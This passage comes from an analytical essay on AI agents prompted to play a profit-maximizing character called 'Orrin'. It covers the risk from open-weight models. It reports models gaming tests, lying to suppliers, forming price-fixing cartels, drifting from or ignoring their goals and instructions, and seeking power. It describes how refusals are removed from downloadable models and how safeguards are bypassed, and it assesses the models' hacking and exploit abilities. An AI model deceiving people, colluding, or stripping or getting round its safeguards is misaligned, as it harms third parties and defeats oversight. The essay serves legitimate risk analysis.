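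Such training may also make a model more inclined to maximize, but this is less clear. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its own payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. The model learned to betray, and afterwards it was also more selfish in other tests, including one where a player decides how to share out money. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained models on four games with hidden loopholes, and the models often learned to exploit them for reward without being told to.

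Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, found a less steady pattern. They ran InstrumentalEval on 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think saved at successive points in its post-training. The share of power-seeking answers was 25% after the model had learned from sample answers and 38% after training on pairs of better and worse answers. It peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, then fell to 12% by the end. The exact levels are uncertain, because the two graders agreed on only 69% of answers on average and 55% at the peak. But the larger, 32-billion-parameter version also ended lower than it started, going from 36% to 22%.

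These results are compatible. Jiao and colleagues rewarded selfishness itself, while a model gains nothing from power when it is solving a mathematics problem. Alparslan and colleagues also didn't tell the model to put the objective first, so they measured its default behavior. A model that seldom seeks power by default may still do it well when told to.

### A year in the vending business

The closest thing to a regular test of a summoned maximizer is Vending-Bench, a simulation made by the company Andon Labs. A model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. It is told to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance. That goal has no upper limit, but the model isn't told to play a villain.

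Several models have chosen unethical tactics without being told to. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It also falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

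The Harvard Gazette (2026) reported that Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School saw a similar "broad pattern" of misconduct in their agents, including unpaid refunds and price collusion. They had neither told the agents to cut corners nor forbidden it. Soltes thinks the agents did it deliberately to raise profits.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, given the same role, still joined cartels, but less than earlier Claude models, and no longer showed their deception and power-seeking. It also earned less. Its restraint may have reduced its earnings, or it may just have been worse at business, and one model's results aren't enough to tell which. Either way, a post-trained model with a maximizing goal isn't a pure maximizer, because the Assistant persona still has some influence on how it pursues the goal.

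Claude Opus 5, tested in August 2026, was less scrupulous. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar deals anyway. It broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT and one for Moonshot's Kimi. But ruthlessness hasn't made models good at the business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* quotes an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year. Even the top models earn only a small fraction of that, whereas a real maximizer would earn at least as much as the human.

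### Sliding into maximizing

A model can also keep increasing one quantity when its instructions call for balance. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) had two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, run simple simulations for 100 steps, with ten runs per model. In one simulation, the model had to keep two levels close to their targets, much as a body regulates its temperature and blood sugar. It gained a point for each unit it consumed, but when a level was more than 10 units off target, it lost 10 points for every unit of the gap.

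The models often coped for dozens of steps before losing control. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept increasing the amount it fed the second level. Late in the run it consumed 310, 315, 320 and then 325 units, and it finished almost 11,000 units above the target. By then it was earning just over 300 points a step and losing more than 100,000.

An agent maximizing its score would have stopped much earlier. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest, among other explanations, that the model was copying its own recent actions, which would explain why it chose 325 after 310, 315 and 320. They also suggest that models may fall back on maximizing when they are unsure, and their runs don't show which explanation is right. When there was only one level to control, both models mostly succeeded. Both models are now old, and larger ones may not fail this way. But the runs show that a transcript can look like a maximizer's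 even when the model isn't pursuing any goal.

### Keeping to one goal

Anyone who summons a maximizer for a long job needs it to keep the same goal throughout. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to pressure from competing goals. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, though every model drifted to some degree.

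Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated one of these tests with newer models. The agent ran a fictional hedge fund for maximum profit while messages and news urged it to invest in companies with low emissions. Over 30 steps, only GPT-4o mini, the oldest model, drifted noticeably. The researchers then had each of the other models take over a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted noticeably on their own, carried the drift further. Across several versions of the test, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. The mixture formula would predict roughly this, since a long record of green investments is evidence that the speaker is a green investor.

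A character's past can also outweigh a new order. In another test, the agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its instructions to demand low emissions instead. Qwen3-235B kept pursuing profit, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5 unless it could reason first. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The agent also received messages pushing for profit in the second phase, which made switching harder. Even so, if a summoner orders Orrin to stop after a month of pumping, he could carry on just because the log so far is all about pumping.

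All the agents in these long tests were post-trained, so it is harder to say how long a base model would stay in character as Orrin. A base model has no trained tendency to return to the Assistant, but it also has not been trained to finish a task.

### What the character adds to an obedient model

A user with a model that never refuses could order it, one step at a time, to find a rival's pumps online, look for a flaw in the pumps' software and write code to exploit it. Or the user could summon Orrin, tell him about the rival and leave him to act without further orders.

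Both approaches run on the same weights, so Orrin can't write an exploit that the model couldn't have written in response to a plain request. A character can still bring out ability that a clumsy prompt leaves unused, as when the GPT-3 user got a clever answer by asking how a super-smart AI would reply. It can also make the model worse at the job, if the model plays a maximizer by making threats and speeches.

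Orrin does show initiative. Given only the goal of more salt, he may decide for himself that the off switch is a problem, and then that the rival is too. When one plan fails, he tries another without waiting for orders. Some of this initiative comes from the software around the model, such as the continuous mode that kept ChaosGPT running, and a model may not need a character to show it. OpenAI's agents set their own subgoals and attacked Hugging Face for days, though no one had asked them to be maximizers.

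Orrin mostly saves time for a skilled attacker, who already knows what to ask for next. He is more useful to someone who doesn't, because he will choose the next step and carry it out, as long as the model is capable of both.

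## How hard is it to remove refusals from a downloadable model?

A user can often get Orrin to scheme just by asking, since post-trained models seldom refused a power-seeking role in Hoscilowicz's tests. Refusals are more of an obstacle when Orrin needs something plainly harmful, such as code for breaking into a rival's pumps. The user of a closed model has to get around these refusals in every conversation, but someone who has downloaded the weights can remove them permanently by changing the weights.

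### What removal costs

People remove a model's refusals mainly by training it a little further on examples of compliance or by editing its weights directly to weaken whatever produces the refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Afterwards the model refused only about 1% of harmful requests, according to *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) by Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that studies how terrorists use technology.

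Removing refusals may not cost much more for larger models. *Kimi K2.5*, an automatically drafted summary of an independent evaluation, reports that one tester spent under $500 and about ten hours removing refusals from the model of that name, an earlier release from Moonshot. Its refusals fell from 100% to 5%, and it kept its core abilities. This is a second-hand account of a single attempt. Hadley writes that direct editing gets harder as models grow and often damages the largest ones, but he also notes that people have removed refusals from large open-weight models within days of release.

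Removing refusals also takes less skill than it used to. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that it once required a senior data scientist at a leading lab. Free software now automates the work, and Schwartz says a $400 laptop is enough. But such a laptop can hold only a small model, so needing a server is still a barrier for a model the size of Kimi K3.

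The results of removing refusals vary. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) gave unsafe requests to 20 modified models that anyone could download. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models, and some modified models with 14 billion parameters were as compliant as others with 70 billion. Hadley's team tested two models with their refusals removed on requests for help with terrorism, and the models complied with 89% and 100% of them. Most of these models came from volunteers with different methods and standards, so an "uncensored" label doesn't guarantee that a model will answer everything.

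### Why the knowledge survives

Refusals are easy to remove because refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves its knowledge in place. A model learns most of its chemistry in pre-training. Refusal training makes it decline certain questions about poisons but doesn't erase the chemistry, which the model also needs to answer harmless questions. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model could determine whether it refused, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Someone can remove refusals by disabling that part, without teaching the model anything new.

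*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured willingness and knowledge separately in ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. It tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but cover biology, chemistry and computer security relevant to weapons and attacks. It counted the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's choice, so it could measure knowledge even in models inclined to refuse. It tested willingness with more than 1,100 openly dangerous requests, and another model judged whether each reply complied.

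On the biology questions, the Llama models scored from about 55% at 1 billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion, and removing the refusals barely changed those scores. But it greatly increased compliance with dangerous requests, from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95% afterward.

Dombrowski and colleagues estimate how much dangerous help a user can get from a model by multiplying the two:

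effective dangerous capability = knowledge score × compliance rate

The largest Llama model has a knowledge score of 0.85. If removing its refusals raises compliance from 0.05 to 0.95, the product of knowledge and compliance rises from about 0.04 to about 0.81. The difference, about 0.77, is called the safety gap. The smallest Llama model has a knowledge score of 0.55, so the same change in compliance produces a gap of only about 0.50.

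The gap grew with model size in both families. If removing refusals works equally well on large and small models, this follows from the formula, because larger models have more knowledge for refusals to block. For nearly all the Llama models, the product stayed below 0.05 until the refusals were removed, so a developer who tested only the original models would have seen little reason to worry more about the largest ones.

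The multiple-choice format probably understates the growth. Guessing among four letters scores 25% on average, and a standard correction for guessing turns 55% and 85% into 40% and 80%. The gap then doubles from the smallest Llama to the largest instead of growing by about half. But the product may be too high at every size. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that a model could be worse at answering dangerous questions than at answering the harmless ones used in their place. Choosing the right letter is also much easier than guiding somebody through months of laboratory work or running a salt works.

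### Does it work on every model?

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models had extra defenses. The tampering included training on harmful examples, training on harmless ones, and interfering with a model's internal activity while it ran. For each combination of model and method, the researchers tried 40 variations to find the most damaging one.

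They scored replies from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. They counted a result only if the altered model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because removing refusals can easily damage a model's general abilities. Without this rule, one Qwen model became highly compliant, but its accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18%, which would make it of little use for harmful tasks.

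Even with the rule, at least one method raised the score above 0.74 for each of the 21 models, including those with extra defenses. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller trials, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.88 and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93, so larger models were not obviously harder to alter. Training on harmless material also made models more willing to help with harmful requests, so a business that adapts a model to its own paperwork may weaken the model's refusals by accident.

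In the benchmark, which also included base models, post-training had no consistent effect on how easily someone could turn a model to harmful use. Among the Qwen3 models, the post-trained versions generally scored lower after tampering than the base versions, because they refused more and their harmful answers were lower in quality. At 4 billion parameters, the post-trained model averaged 0.76 across the malicious methods and the base model averaged 0.84. Among the Llama 3 models, the post-trained versions usually scored higher, because they refused about as often as the base versions but gave better answers. The difference was slight except at 1 billion parameters.

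A model can score low without refusing. Before any tampering, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model scored 0.31 and its post-trained version scored 0.64. Hossain and colleagues read the replies and concluded that the base model was probably just bad at following instructions.

### A stripped model is not quite the original

Removing refusals can make a model worse at ordinary tasks, depending on the method. Dombrowski and colleagues had another model grade answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. Removing refusals through further training lowered the ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while editing the model directly hardly changed them.

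Direct editing can still change how a model makes decisions. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) gave two models, and versions of them edited to remove refusals, the same weekly briefings on 60 companies on the Warsaw stock exchange and asked whether each share would rise or fall. Neither original ever refused the task, so any difference was a side effect of the editing. The edited models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one family and 7.4 in the other, and used fewer hedging words when criticizing their own choices. One became slightly less confident in its predictions, and the other became more confident. None of the four models had any skill at picking shares, so the editing changed their dispositions rather than their skill.

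If the same optimism carried over to Orrin, he might estimate a 2% chance that the board will shut the works when the true chance is 5%, and see less reason to plan around it. That would make him a slightly worse maximizer, but two models betting on shares are weak evidence for this.

Much of the Assistant's character also seems to survive the removal of refusals. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at a research center in Nebraska, told NPR that some stripped models respond to a plan to build a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm. A stripped model is therefore an eager assistant without objections by default, and the user still has to summon Orrin with a prompt.

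### Ready-made models and paid hosting

Most people who want a stripped model can download one that someone else has made. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched more widely and counted 3,471 original stripped models published between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. These totals are approximate because an AI classifier sorted the models and no human checked the results. Production rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338 after the release of a program that strips a model with a single command.

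Stripped models are hard to withdraw because copies stay up when the original comes down. Other people repackage each original 2.4 times on average, often to fit it on a home computer. But a count of several thousand is a poor measure of the danger these models pose, because about 41% of the entries that 10a Labs found have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that lead on hacking tests.

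Stripped versions of larger models have also started to appear. Stokel-Walker found stripped versions of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face and an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1. The maker of one of the GLM-5.3 versions says it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. In a test by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request after its refusals were removed.

Few people can run a model of that size at home, but some companies now rent out stripped models. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one stripped model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models. A year later the choice was wider. 10a Labs describes a company that charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its uncensored models. In summer 2026 Hadley warned that somebody might offer a stripped frontier model as a hosted service. By early September a start-up was selling something close to that, a version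 of GLM-5.3 without its refusals, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Mills reports in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (2026) that the service costs $20 a month.

With a hosted model, the summoner doesn't have to pay for a server, but a company can again see requests and close accounts. The start-up's model still won't write text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm. A company that sells access to a model that rarely refuses has little commercial reason to block much else, but it could, and the police could ask it for records. Somebody planning a serious crime may prefer to rent bare hardware and load the model themselves.

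### Is a willing model a harmful one?

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the main programs for removing refusals from models, told Stokel-Walker that doing so turns a model into nothing more than "an answering machine". He compares AI to a search engine, which criminals also use. He objects to a handful of companies deciding what everyone may ask, and he fears that the powerful would keep their power forever if only they had unrestricted models.

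Stripped models have legitimate uses. Schwartz mentions catching criminals and researching computer security, and Hunter says police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. 10a Labs classed 25% of 1,643 programs built around stripped models as explicitly malicious. The other 75%, many of them general chatbots, could serve good or bad purposes.

Weidmann is right that willingness alone does no damage. If a chatbot only answers questions, somebody has to ask for something harmful and then act on the reply. The argument is weaker for Orrin, who chooses his own next step. Suppose his user asks only for more salt, and Orrin decides that sabotaging the rival's pumps would help. The harmful idea then comes from the character, and a refusal might have stopped it, much as the second agent refused to help ChaosGPT. Removing refusals takes away that check even when the user means no harm. The check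 was already weak, since models with their refusals intact formed cartels and lied to suppliers in Andon Labs' vending simulations.

### Base model or stripped model?

A base model has no refusal training to remove, but it follows instructions poorly, so it usually needs some instruction training before it is much use as an agent.

When Hossain and colleagues tampered with base models, training on compliant answers also taught the models to answer questions. The base version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had a worst-case score of 0.89, slightly above the post-trained version's 0.85. For somebody who only wants answers to forbidden questions, a base model with a little training may do as well as a post-trained model with its refusals removed.

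That training won't turn a base model into an agent that can keep working towards a goal for days. The skills needed for that come from extensive post-training, as did GLM-5.3's gain in hacking ability. Someone who removes the refusals from a finished model can keep most of those skills for a few hundred dollars, or for nothing if a stripped copy is already online. Starting from the base model, if the developer has published one, would mean reproducing the developer's post-training.

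The stripped model is therefore usually more practical for a summoner who wants Orrin to carry out tasks. A base model suits someone who would rather write the opening of Orrin's log than give orders, or a researcher who wants to see what a maximizer looks like before post-training.

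## Are freely available models capable enough for a summoned maximizer to matter?

Removing a model's refusals makes it willing to help Orrin, but he is still limited by what it can do. To sabotage a rival's pumps, he needs a model with the skill to find a flaw in the pumps' software and write code that exploits it. The model also needs the endurance to work through dozens of steps, noticing when one has failed and trying something else. A highly skilled model can still fail partway through a long job.

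The capability gap between free and closed models also determines *r*, the harm a free model allows as a fraction of the harm a closed one would allow. Most of the evidence on *r* concerns hacking ability, which several government institutes now test.

### How many months behind?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hacking ability of two open-weight models with that of older closed models. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some suited to a technically minded novice and some to an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched a closed model nearly seven months older.

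AISI therefore puts the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, at 4 to 7 months. Similar estimates appear in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
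| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | Leading models | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

These figures don't show the gap narrowing steadily. AISI's estimate fell, but Epoch AI's overall lag rose slightly, and Epoch's latest figure for hacking is back within AISI's range for 2025. The two open-weight models that AISI tested also matched closed models from before a big jump in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its results can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat those advances.

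A lag in months also doesn't reliably show the difference in ability, which depends heavily on the test. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with three closed models, after switching off the closed models' outer safeguards so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores.

| Test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 |
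| Fixing reported software bugs | 75.3 | 73.6 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 80.1 |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | About 32 | 70.5 |
| Turning known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | Not given | 57.2 |

The free models come close to the best closed one on exam questions but score only about half as high on rewriting programs. CAISI keeps the rewriting test private, so developers can't tune their models to it. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* likewise estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that companies hosting open-weight models may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. CAISI avoided that problem by running the models on its own cloud servers.

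### What changed with GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company trained the model in controlled environments to find security flaws, then held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls.

Z.ai's new model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, about the same as Claude Mythos 5's 83.8%, according to Z.ai's own figures, which the journalists Baptista and Chen reported. GLM-5.3 was worse at turning flaws into working attacks, or exploits, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

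Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic then ran their own tests of GLM-5.3, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.3 produced 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 failed about seven times out of eight, but Mythos Preview did only slightly better, and Anthropic had thought that model too risky to offer to anyone but selected defenders.

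Anthropic sells a closed rival to GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but testers without that interest also found increased hacking ability. In its own September assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

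The AI security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attacks based on real incidents. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). It still trails the leading models, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026).

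Some of the skill these tests measure may be memory. In another of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 had to spot flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. It had often seen the original code in training, and code it reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Memory of public code wouldn't help Orrin with a rival's private pump software. Irregular saw closed models rely on memory too, so it may inflate the scores of both open and closed models more than it distorts the comparison between them.

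### Six versions of Firefox

In a study by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 couldn't rely on memory, because it came out before the software it had to attack. Mozilla publishes the code of security fixes for its Firefox browser some time before users receive them. An attacker can study a fix for clues to the flaw and attack everyone who hasn't updated yet. Developing an attack this way used to take a lot of time and expertise.

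In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that they and their colleagues gave this job to GLM-5.3. The model had up to 48 hours and could use only what was public when each Firefox version came out. For all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, it built a web page that could take a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

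Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. GLM-5.3's six out of six isn't necessarily better, because it needed only one usable fix per version, while Anthropic counted every fix separately. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla has since repaired it, which should make such attacks harder.

The researchers spent about $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome with GLM-5.3, and it failed. They had also spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, partly to build a realistic test environment, so the $1,000 is the price of one more attack after the preparation is done.

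### Did anything refuse?

GLM-5.3 did not refuse to attack Firefox, and no company hosting it intervened. Ament and colleagues had described the work as a security exercise, but otherwise behaved as real attackers would. GLM-5.3 also attempted all 13 of Irregular's scenarios. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

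In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that simply asked it to develop an exploit. Defenders make such requests every day, so a developer can't easily train a model to refuse them all. Someone who summons Orrin to attack software may therefore be able to use the official model, rather than one stripped of its refusal training, by not stating a malicious purpose.

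### Thirty-two steps

A model's ability to keep working through a long task is harder to measure than its skill. One of AISI's simulations, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and can use up to 100 million tokens.

GLM-5.2 matched the closed Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such a run doesn't show why a model stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill for that step or been unable to keep planning and acting for so long. Orrin could recover more easily from a missing skill, since his summoner might get help with one step from a person or another model. Poor endurance would spoil every long task he tried, including running the salt works.

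Kimi K3, a newer model, soon got past that point. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two finished six and seven times out of ten.

A small difference in reliability at each step adds up over a long attack. Suppose a model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and a single failure ends the run. The probability of finishing *n* steps is then

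*p*ⁿ

In a 32-step attack, a model that finishes one run in ten has a per-step success rate *p* of about 93%, and one that finishes seven in ten has a *p* of about 99%. If the attack were ten times as long, the first model would almost never finish, and the second would finish about 3% of the time.

Real attacks don't fit the formula exactly, because some steps are harder than others and models can recover from mistakes. The formula predicts that Kimi K3 would average about 12 steps, but it managed 17. Still, the formula shows how small improvements at each step could take a model from never finishing long jobs to finishing them fairly often.

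The research organization METR measures endurance by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. A single simulation can't establish a time horizon, but on this 20-hour task the best closed models finished more than half of their runs, while Kimi K3 finished well under half.

### Trying again

A summoner can make up for some unreliability by running the model again. If each run has a one-in-ten chance of success, 22 runs give a 90% chance of at least one success. This would work in The Last Ones, where no defenders are watching and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, the first failed attempt could get Orrin locked out.

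UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. They don't extend this conclusion to well-defended networks. With popular software, though, an attacker can study a copy in private. In Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 could crash its own copy of Firefox, work out what had gone wrong and try something else without alerting anybody. So free models may be a bigger threat to widely used programs than to any one well-defended network.

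GLM-5.3's work on Firefox also shows that a free model can keep at a task for as long as two days, at least when it can check its own progress. But Z.ai's timed test suggests that GLM-5.3 gains less from extra time than the best closed model, Mythos 5. When the time limit rose from two hours to six, GLM-5.3 went from 105 completed exploit tasks to 130, a gain of 24%, while Mythos 5 went from 181 to 247, a gain of 36%.

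Some evidence of endurance comes from outside hacking too. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 came second on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects. Software gives a model quick and definite feedback, because a program either runs or doesn't. The feedback from running a business is much vaguer, and even the best closed models earned little when running a simulated vending machine.

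Orrin also has to stick to the task the summoner sets. CAISI tested whether hostile instructions planted in emails, calendar entries and documents could divert a model from its task. The publicly known attacks never diverted GLM-5.2, but attacks that adapted to it succeeded sooner than they did against closed US models. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to write out code from memory, and it repeatedly did so anyway to reach the right answer. A summoner might reasonably worry that Orrin would likewise ignore an order to leave the town's water supply alone.

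### Would a base model do as well?

Every model in these tests had been through post-training, which accounts for much of the skill the tests measure. GLM-5.3 gained 30 points over GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench through expanded reinforcement learning and artificial practice environments, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo found that GLM-5.1 matched Anthropic's Opus at finding bugs, while GLM-5, built on the same base, did less well.

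Two finished models with the same base can score 30 points apart, so the base model alone would probably score below both. Its pre-training covers a great deal about software and security, but it hasn't practiced running commands, reading the results and trying again. The pre-training text includes accounts of people doing this, so the model might manage a few steps before it began to invent the computer's replies as well as write its own commands.

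Iozzo also found that a good harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its commands, closes most of the gap between open-weight models and Opus. A harness could prevent a base model from making up the computer's replies, but it couldn't so easily improve the model's choice of what command to try next.

DeepSeek V4-Pro is apparently the only free model in these tests with a published base version, and it is the weakest of those free models at hacking. Even the finished V4-Pro did not get as far in The Last Ones as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. So a summoner who insists on a model that never learned to refuse has to give up a lot of ability.

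Z.ai's progress also means a model's scores at release may underestimate what people can eventually do with it. Another group with enough computing power and expertise could train the public weights of GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 further in the same way.

### What it costs to run Orrin

Freely available models are cheaper to run as well as harder to control. A full 100-million-token run of The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same run would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The difference was similar on short tasks that both Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro always solved, which cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 each with V4-Pro.

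Those are prices for a hosted service. Somebody who wants privacy needs hardware, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with some of NVIDIA's most powerful chips. GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of the newer model, is easier to run privately. It has 320 billion parameters, and Z.ai released it under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A programmer's post on jyn.dev, *a year to fix security*, puts the hardware for it at about $5,000 to $15,000.

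Orrin would need to run for much longer than one attack takes. If the $1,000 that Epoch AI spent on each Firefox version pays for about two days of work, a month would cost around $15,000. That would deter most pranksters but few criminal gangs, and an army could easily afford it.

Hardware also limits how easily Orrin could copy himself. A closed model would first have to steal its own weights. Orrin's are open, so he can download them from a public website, but he would need another machine large enough to run them. Most of the office computers he might break into are far too small, so he would have to take over a powerful server or find the money to rent one. The Last Ones tests only the break-in. To survive by copying himself, Orrin would also have to install the model, keep it running and pay the bills without anyone noticing.

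### Salt, germs and governments

The evidence that freely available models could help a summoned maximizer is weaker for biology than for hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than US models did. But CAISI scored only compliance and relevant detail, not accuracy, so a confident recipe that doesn't work could score well. GLM-5.2's exam results suggest that its scientific knowledge is close to that of closed models, but someone still has to do the laboratory work. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

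So *r* varies by task, even within hacking. If test scores are used to measure harm, GLM-5.3's *r* against Mythos 5 is about 1 for finding known flaws, 0.7 on ExploitBench and 0.5 for exploit tasks finished in six hours. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 finished one run for every seven by the best closed model, so its *r* is about 0.14. But harm isn't proportional to test scores. If an attacker needs only one working exploit, a model that can write five is no more useful than a model that can write one. An attacker who needs to complete all 32 steps gets little from a model that usually stops at 17.

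On these figures, Orrin can already do real damage. With a few thousand dollars and a summoner who has done the preparation, he could probably exploit a recently fixed browser flaw against people who haven't updated, and sometimes work his way through a small company's neglected network. If the rival salt works has an old control system that nobody watches, he has a fair chance of stopping the pumps, especially if his summoner gives him a foothold. His chances would be much lower against a bank with a security team, or against Chrome.

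None of these tests comes close to showing that Orrin could take over a company, a town or a government. He would have to spend months or years persuading people to keep working for him, raising money and dealing with opponents who change their tactics. The Last Ones has no opponents, and GLM-5.3 had at most two days to attack each version of Firefox. Closed models haven't demonstrated this ability either, so nobody can use the capability lag to estimate when a free model might have it.

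## How much risk does an open release add?

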